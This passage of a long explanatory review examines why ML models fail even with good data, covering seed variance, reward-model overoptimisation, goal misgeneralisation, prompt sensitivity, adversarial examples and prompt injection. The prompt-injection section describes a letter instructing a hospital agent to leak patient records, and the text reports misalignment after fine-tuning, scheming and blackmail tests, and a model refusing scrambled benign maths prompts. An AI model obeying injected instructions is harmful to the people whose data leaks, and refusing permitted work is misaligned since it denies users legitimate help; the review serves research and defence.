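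The leak rates come from one model and one scenario with a single prompt, and another language model judged the answers. Dixit also tested for blackmail, which stayed below 3% throughout, and tests for scheming found no scheming in any of the models. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts after every kind of fine-tuning, so a developer relying on them could not have told the worst dataset from the mildest. A log of the instructions given to Gemini would have distinguished the cleaned records from those that were harmless from the start, but it would not have shown that the harmless ones more than tripled the rate of leaks.

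## Experiments that keep the data and change the training

If two models learn from identical data but behave differently, inspecting the data could not have shown which of them would fail. Researchers create this situation by changing one part of the training and keeping the data the same. The change can be as small as a different random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Nobody chooses a seed for its effect on a model's behaviour, but it determines the network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples.

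### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour and colleagues carried out the founding study of this effect in 2020. Their simulated epidemic gave conflicting forecasts from the same early case counts. They also trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million other images, on ImageNet. These copies differed only in the seed and random initialisation used for fine-tuning.

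Every copy then classified the ordinary held-out images, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
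| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. A developer could not have used the held-out test to find the best copy, because scores on that test were not clearly correlated with accuracy on the distorted images.

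Models with similar average accuracy can also make different predictions. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but a typical pair disagreed on 51% of its images, compared with 16% of ordinary images.

Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, and a lucky seed would have recovered only a few of them. Most of the loss comes from brittleness that all 50 copies share. BiT lost much less, which may well be because it was trained on more images, although it is also a larger network. But when the contrast changed, BiT's accuracy varied more from copy to copy than ResNet-50's did, perhaps partly because ResNet-50 was right only 9% of the time and so had little room to vary.

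### Cameras and pronouns

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random initialisation for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs was unlikely to be the only reason (p = 0.007). Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but behaved quite differently on the fifth. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on the random initialisation.

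The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance in only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03).

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch five times on the same text from Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They then correlated the differences in similarity ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

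The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their ratings matched human ratings about equally well on the ordinary test. In a second task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The more accurate models were not reliably more or less stereotyped. The models could therefore learn the task without a strong stereotype, and the data did not determine how strong a stereotype each model learned.

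On a public test of stereotypes, the five versions of BERT differed by 3.35 points, more than the top six models on the leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. An auditor who tested one model from each of two companies could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of better data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such a test result applies only to the trained model tested, not to the method that produced it.

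BERT is much smaller than current language models, but Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on insecure code suggest that larger models have the same problem. Of the open models they trained twice, three became misaligned in only one of the two runs.

### A survival model that broke medical rules

Developers can also hold the data fixed and restrict what the model may learn from them. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 American patients treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Even after training on 68,345 records, their model, which combined many decision trees, sometimes predicted better survival as the tumour's stage or the level of a blood marker rose, with everything else held fixed.

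Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve the chance of survival. They trained a second model on the same records and constrained it to follow these rules. Both models had an AUROC of 0.77, so they ranked patients equally well.

The researchers then trained 300 pairs of models at each of 18 dataset sizes, from 100 to 8,000 records. The rules improved accuracy with only 100 or 200 records and made no measurable difference with more. Rules that contradicted medical knowledge made the model worse. The data were good enough to expose false rules, but the held-out test could not show whether a model obeyed the true ones.

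Underspecification may not be the whole explanation. The difference between the two models' predictions shrank as the datasets grew, but then levelled off. If the only problem were too few records, it should have kept shrinking. A lasting difference suggests that the records contain patterns that break the rules, and that the unrestricted model learned those patterns correctly. Tumour stage was missing for 30% of the patients, and the selected patients were healthier than those in the full database. Vallon and colleagues name selection bias and noise as possible causes of such behaviour. Better records might therefore also have helped, although the clinicians' rules corrected the behaviour without them. The two models' equal scores also come only from patients in the same database, so it is unclear which model would do better elsewhere.

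### Pushing a proxy too far

Developers also choose what a model should maximise and how strongly to optimise for it. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what the developer wants, which is answers that people would prefer.

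Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a proxy for the true score. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced people, and its score counted as the true one. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher, so every label was correct by the experiment's standard. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and used them as proxies.

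One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the chosen answers drift further from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. They call its square root d, and found that the true score follows

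R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, all the improvement is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than without optimisation.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of 10 answers raises the true score by 0.90, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by 1.25, but choosing the best of 60,000 raises it by only 1.16. The proxy score keeps rising because a larger sample has a higher maximum on average. A developer who watched only the proxy would think going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers was an improvement.

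For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the improvement falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although it seems to grow roughly in proportion to d.

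Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain why the true score falls. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy, because part of a very high proxy score would probably be noise. But it would still rise. Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model would learn to favour length, and optimisation would then lengthen answers well past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

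Larger reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons had smaller values of β and so withstood more optimisation. A developer can also stop optimising earlier. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model, though this result may depend on the settings.

### What more comparisons buy

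With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons also raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but training once on four times as many helped substantially.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true score that any amount of optimisation could reach. This peak grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

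That is very slow growth. If the formula held that far, a developer who had gone from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would need about 1.2 billion to get the same improvement again. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and would put the number needed at 150 million. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit in a simplified model, where the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The improvement is at most

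σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. The formula uses the smaller of two quantities, so adding either optimisation or comparisons is useless when the other is the limiting factor. The limit is the same whether or not the labels contain errors. In the experiments, the same kind of curve still fitted well after random noise had changed about a third of the labels. Cleaning the labels would therefore not have prevented the slow growth.

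Both studies used a model in place of human raters. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the proxy, so they have not yet tested the formula on the kind of training developers use.

The coverage of the comparisons may matter more than their number. Gao and colleagues considered a developer who divides the optimisation into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. They calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, this adds βd log k to the final true score under reinforcement learning. Fresh comparisons include the unusual answers that the model has begun to write, which the original ones could not. A developer can apply this data remedy only during training. An audit of the original dataset would come too early to find those answers.

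### The right reward and the wrong goal

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

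The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the full reward in every training level. The researchers call this **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training. This differs from reward misspecification, in which the unwanted behaviour scores well, because the CoinRun agent scored badly under the same reward it was trained on.

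Success rates can hide the failure because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due only to skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with one that treated the coin as invisible.

The researchers also examined the agent's two parts. One chose the moves, and the other, called the critic, estimated how much reward was to come. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different goals from the same experience, and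 neither had learned the intended goal of reaching the coin.

A program generated each training level with a different layout. This variety taught the agent to handle obstacles, but the coin was still always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

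This remedy changed the data, and it worked well. It was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was at first always in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

### How far varied data would go

These repairs suggest that sufficiently varied data would prevent such failures. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how much variety is enough. They built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, such as levels with the cheese away from the corner. With ordinary training, the agent learned the intended goal in two of the games only when these levels made up about 10% of the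 total, while 1% was enough in the third.

A few such levels may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops when the agent's average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only 1% of the levels have cheese away from the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training can therefore stop with this agent, even though the data contain clear evidence that its goal is wrong.

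Abdel Sadek and colleagues then kept the source of levels the same and changed the objective to one based on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A second procedure searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on such levels much more often. In the corner game, every regret-based method they tried succeeded when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels.

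The most advanced method succeeded in all three games even when these levels made up only 0.001% of the total. However, it used an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each maze, which is rarely possible in real tasks. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. If the original set contained none of these levels, training succeeded only when the method could create them by editing others.

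So varied data can prevent goal misgeneralisation if they include cases that separate the two goals and the reward is correct in those cases. It is hard to know which cases to include. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem. Nothing in the training levels showed whether colour or shape mattered, and a designer might not have thought to ask. Similarly, training on photographs from the fifth type of camera would probably have made the copies of the retinal classifier behave more alike on that camera, but not necessarily on a sixth.

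The cause of some faults in the data is unclear until someone considers what the designers wanted. Winkler and colleagues, whose work D'Amour and colleagues discuss, found that a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so changing the seed would not have reliably fixed the problem. Removing or varying the marks could have broken the link, and a careful data inspector might have noticed them.

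More varied data doesn't help when the reward is wrong. Gao and colleagues treated their large reward model as the truth, but they point out that human raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More ratings from people who could not tell the difference would have rewarded the same trick, even with a wider variety of balls. The hospital that predicts bills has the same problem, and so do the developers whose models became misaligned after training rewarded them for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule. Training on a wider range of tasks would still have rewarded cheating wherever the rule had the same flaws, so the developers would have to change the rule.

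## Experiments that change the inputs after training

Researchers can keep a trained model's parameters fixed and vary its inputs to see which changes make it fail. These experiments show how misleading a good score on the held-out test can be when inputs change, whether by accident or on purpose. They do not show whether the data or the training caused the weakness.

### Damaged images and unfamiliar hospitals

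The easiest way to measure the effect of a distribution shift is to damage the test images. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection, contains ImageNet test images with added noise, blur and similar faults. The images still show the same objects, so their labels remain correct, and the researcher knows exactly what changed. D'Amour and colleagues used pixelated and blurred images of this kind.

Newly collected test images are more realistic. Researchers gather them by repeating the procedure used for the original test set, then check whether models do equally well on them. Yalta and Yalta's evidence that narrow data causes robustness failures came from such a test. The result is harder to interpret because the new images may simply be more difficult to classify.

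For a medical model, the equivalent is a set of records from a hospital or region that supplied none of the training data. Suppose the hospital's risk score ranks patients less accurately at a second hospital. The patients there may be older, the laboratory may use different machines, and the doctors may choose diagnosis codes differently. Anyone planning to use the score there would need to know about the loss of accuracy, but they could not tell from the test which difference caused it.

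*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that robustness to artificial changes to images does not necessarily carry over to changes that arise in the real world. It also calls the task of testing a classifier on every possible corruption ill-posed, because nobody can formally define the full set.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on shifted images too, so a high score after a shift may reflect nothing more than general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates the two with a measure called effective robustness. The researchers tested 204 image models. They took the models that had received no special treatment for robustness and fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is the difference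 between its actual score and this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

Suppose untreated models that score 70%, 75% and 80% on ordinary images usually score 57%, 63% and 69% on new photographs. A model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 70% on new photographs then has an effective robustness of one point, because it scores one point above the expected 69%. Now suppose a training technique takes a model from 75% and 63% to 70% and 60%. The new version scores three points above the 57% expected of a 70% model, but it is worse than the original on both tests. The researchers therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a technique causes, which is minus three points in this example.

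Only a few of the models scored above zero on both measures, and none scored high on both. CLIP, a later model, was robust mainly because its training images were varied. Better data has therefore improved robustness to natural shifts, which most special techniques had failed to do.

### The layout of a question

Early language models were highly sensitive to trivial differences in how a question was written. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which changing only spacing, separators and capital letters shifted the accuracy of some models by up to 76 percentage points.

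*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews other results from the same year. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed which models performed best. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored 9% with the worst wording and 45 points higher with the best. An organisation that compared two models using a single wording could easily have picked the wrong one.

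More capable models are less sensitive to how a prompt is written. *Prompt Design at Scale* describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on instructions written as plain text and in three structured formats. No format was always best, and the choice affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 but still mattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that models are now sensitive to different things. GPT-3 often needed carefully chosen examples in the right order. Later models can do without them, but their behaviour may still depend on the requested output format, the tools available and how a task is divided into turns.

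Some of what looks like poor reasoning is a formatting fault. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) varied the instructions about output format across four models, seven tasks and 140,000 answers, and found that some models were far more sensitive to these changes than others. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer. For example, if a model works out the right dose but surrounds it with text that the program cannot interpret, the benchmark counts the answer as wrong. A hospital whose software reads the output would have the same problem. Constrained decoding, which blocks any output that breaks the required format, can prevent this fault without changing the data or the model's parameters.

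### Reworded problems and irrelevant sentences

Researchers have also changed the content of questions. GSM-Symbolic, a test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences and found that these easily led language models to wrong answers. For example, a model given a problem in which Tom bought 12 apples, five of them green, might subtract the five when asked how many he bought.

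One proposed remedy is to have the model write a short program and let a computer calculate the answer. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found this method the least robust of those it tested on GSM-Symbolic, probably because current models no longer need much help with arithmetic. If a model misunderstands the problem, it will write the wrong program, and the computer will run it as written.

Irrelevant information still reduces accuracy, especially in small models. In *DAGGER* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost 14 to 20 percentage points and generated about five times as much text as standard models. The most harmful additions gave quantities for a person or object closely related to the one in the question.

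Larger models handle distracting statements better. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles with up to 20 such statements, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less accuracy than the others. Adding 600 tokens of meaningless filler to the original puzzles made little difference, so the distractions mattered much more than the extra length. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong.

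*Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that reasoning models and agents remain highly fragile when their input contains irrelevant material. Changing the training reward to take account of the model's reasons as well as its answer improved robustness considerably.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried harsher changes, rewriting problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Some versions inserted "not not" before words or reversed the word order. Others mixed two problems together or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. They included decoding instructions wherever the text needed them. The table shows the average loss of accuracy for five of the eight models.

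| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost accuracy because it refused most prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack, though they did not test this. If they are right, a defence against deliberate manipulation made the model more brittle.

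These rewrites are a demanding test of brittleness because many of them add a decoding task to the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, which penalised models that used many tokens for decoding. All the models handled simple word substitutions fairly well. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99% to 65% on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down the grid instead of side to side. Strong models therefore still have weaknesses that are hard to predict.

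In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated, unscrambled problems in a row. The open models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. The models' own work on the earlier problems seems to have acted as irrelevant text.

The leading models have thus become much less sensitive to layout and wording, and somewhat less sensitive to distraction. Smaller open models have improved less. This matters for data governance because a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers may well choose one of these smaller models, and would gain privacy but lose some robustness.

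### How tiny changes add up

An attacker can do far more damage with a small change than an accident of the same size would. A linear model shows why. Suppose an image classifier gives each picture the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d

and labels it a cat if the score is above zero. An attacker may change each of the d inputs by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Input i then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

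ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.01, each input shifts the score by 0.0001. With 100 inputs the score moves by 0.01, and with 10,000 it moves by 1. In the second case, a picture that scored −0.5 would score +0.5, although no pixel had changed noticeably.

If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel out. The typical movement is then ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 10,000 inputs this is 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Neural networks are nonlinear, but many behave almost linearly over very small changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument in 2014 to explain why they are so vulnerable to adversarial changes.

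The derivation does not depend on bad data. It would hold even if the weights were the best possible ones for the task and had been learned from perfect labels. More examples may help, as Schmidt and colleagues' calculations showed, but only by changing the weights.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors under random noise have the same origin. The linear model supports this. If a picture has a score of 1, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.43 to every input pushes the score below zero about 1% of the time. An attacker can bring the same score down to zero by changing each input by 0.01. Both effects depend on the same score and weights, so making the model more robust to one should also make it more robust to the other. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend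 that people who develop defences also test them on collections such as ImageNet-C.

However, the benefit may be small, and a classifier that almost never fails under random noise can still be easy to attack. Cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million would require raising the score from 1 to about 2, which would only double the change an attacker needs, from 0.01 to 0.02.

### Images that look mislabelled

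Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, examined where this weakness comes from. They call any pattern that a classifier can compute from an image a feature, f(x). With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, δ, to each image:

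E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A dog's ears are a robust feature, because an attacker cannot remove them by changing each pixel slightly. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary photographs also contain features that are useful but not robust. People don't notice these features, but training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". To a person, the result looks like a mislabelled photograph of a dog. They built whole training sets this way, trained new classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

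| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class fixed for each old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The 43.7% in the bottom row is the most remarkable result, because the visible features pushed that classifier towards wrong answers. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns from ears and tails will call real dogs cats. Goh pointed out in a response that a small part of the accuracy in the random version may come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened, but that explanation doesn't work for the fixed version.

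A label check would reject nearly every image in the altered sets, even though those sets were enough to train a moderately good classifier. It would accept the original images, which contain the fragile features that attackers exploit. Removing errors from the data would not remove these features, because they are real regularities in correctly labelled photographs.

In another sense, the data are responsible. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was fairly accurate under attack. When they used an ordinary classifier to rebuild the images, the new classifier had almost no robustness. So changing the data can make a classifier much more robust, but the researchers needed a robust classifier first. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*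 (2020) points out that removing the fragile features also reduced accuracy on natural images.

The explanation is incomplete, because Nakkiran constructed attacks that use no useful feature, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such weaknesses can exist alongside the ones they found. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a different, geometric account of the mislabelled images. If all natural images lay on a flat surface at height 0, a classifier could separate cats from guacamole with a boundary that runs one unit below the cats and one unit above the guacamole, labelling everything above it a cat.

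An attacker moves the cat images down two units, across the boundary, and labels them "guacamole". The attacker also moves the guacamole images up two units and labels them "cat". A new classifier trained on these images again puts its boundary one unit from each of them, on the side towards the surface. This boundary is one unit below the cats' original positions and one unit above the guacamole's, where the old boundary was. The new classifier therefore recognises ordinary cats, and no hidden feature of cats is needed to explain this.

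If this account is right, the experiment shows more about how networks form decision boundaries than about patterns in photographs. That would weaken the claim that the fragile features are in the data, but it would not add support for the idea that wrong labels or careless data collection caused the problem.

### Training on attacked images

The standard defence is adversarial training, which looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss after an attack:

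minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

In each round, the procedure alters training images to make the current model fail, then updates the model to classify the altered images correctly. As the model improves, the procedure has to find new alterations. With the usual ten-step search for each alteration, a round takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

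In the linear model, an attack reduces the score in favour of the right answer by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training favours models with a small ‖w‖₁. With ε at 0.01, the attack lowers the score by 1 if the model has ten thousand weights of 0.01, but by only 0.01 if it has a single weight of 1. A model that relies on a few strong features, like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' example, therefore does better under adversarial training than one that relies on thousands of weak features. The stored dataset can stay unchanged because adversarial training creates the altered images as it runs.

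RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to compare defences. In its main CIFAR-10 test, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The table combines a late-2020 copy of the leaderboard with the current best result reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses 186 models from the same leaderboard.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary images | Under attack |
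|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best result in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best result in Bunzel's analysis | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Classifiers have improved, but slowly, and the best one still fails on a quarter of small, simple pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place instead, but with a score of about 74%, so the overall result is much the same. Four published defences on the 2020 list were less than 2% accurate under AutoAttack, although their developers had presented them as robust. A good leaderboard score shows only that these particular attacks failed, whereas a mathematical certificate covers every change up to a given size.

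Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust models with published results for ordinary models of the same architecture. The robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Different teams trained the models, so other training choices may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap appears in nearly every comparison, and only two robust models slightly outperformed their ordinary counterparts. For a hospital that faces few attackers, the harm from several more wrong diagnoses in every hundred could outweigh the benefit of robustness.

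Data played a large part in the progress on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, and found that both more images and more realistic ones improved robustness. They used networks of many sizes to derive formulas that predict how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of the data. The formulas predict that robustness will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

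This prediction needs some caution because it extrapolates to roughly a billion times the computation behind their best network. A better training method could also change the formulas. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that 90% may be close to the highest meaningful score, because people in a small study disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the attacked images. Some attacks had changed the picture so much that the label no longer fitted, so part of the remaining error comes from flaws in the benchmark.

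The leaderboard's main tests also cover only small changes to pixels. They provide no evidence about how models perform when a department adds diagnosis codes to its patients' records, or when someone writes text to mislead a language model.

### Instructions hidden in the input

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material a language model will read, to make the model follow them instead of its user's instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives hidden text on a web page as an example. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to summarise and file referral letters. A letter could contain an instruction to send a patient's records to an outside address. The agent receives both the hospital's instructions and the letter as text, so it may treat the instruction in the letter as a command.

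Checks on the training data cannot catch that sentence, because someone may write it years after training ends. The attack exploits the model's ability to follow written instructions, which developers deliberately teach. Developers can train a model on examples of such attacks, which may well make it more resistant, but they cannot include every attack that someone will later invent.

Recent models are much harder to attack this way. Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%, so allowing 15 attempts raised the attacker's chances about tenfold.

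Most published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them, and Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also used an automated attacker that improved with practice and had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model reasoned before answering and had no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Reporting only the first figure would be much more reassuring than reporting only the second.

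It is hard to say whether these results overstate or understate the risk. The attacker in the test had practised on the same scenarios, and a real attacker would rarely get 200 attempts without someone noticing. But the test attacker had practised against earlier models, and one that practised against Opus 5 itself might have done better. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

Safeguards outside the model helped further. In Anthropic's tests of a web-browsing agent, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without extra protection. No attack succeeded when separate software checked incoming material and blocked dangerous actions. This is a strong result for those scenarios, but The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

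Data governance can still limit the damage through access rules. If the hospital's agent can read letters from outside but has no permission to send records anywhere, a successful injection cannot make it leak them, though it could make the agent file a false summary.

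## Records of systems in use

The hospital risk score trained on next year's bills has a real counterpart. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Auditors usually see only an algorithm's outputs, but these researchers also had its inputs and knew what its maker had trained it to predict, so they could trace the racial bias to its cause.

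### A health score that predicted costs

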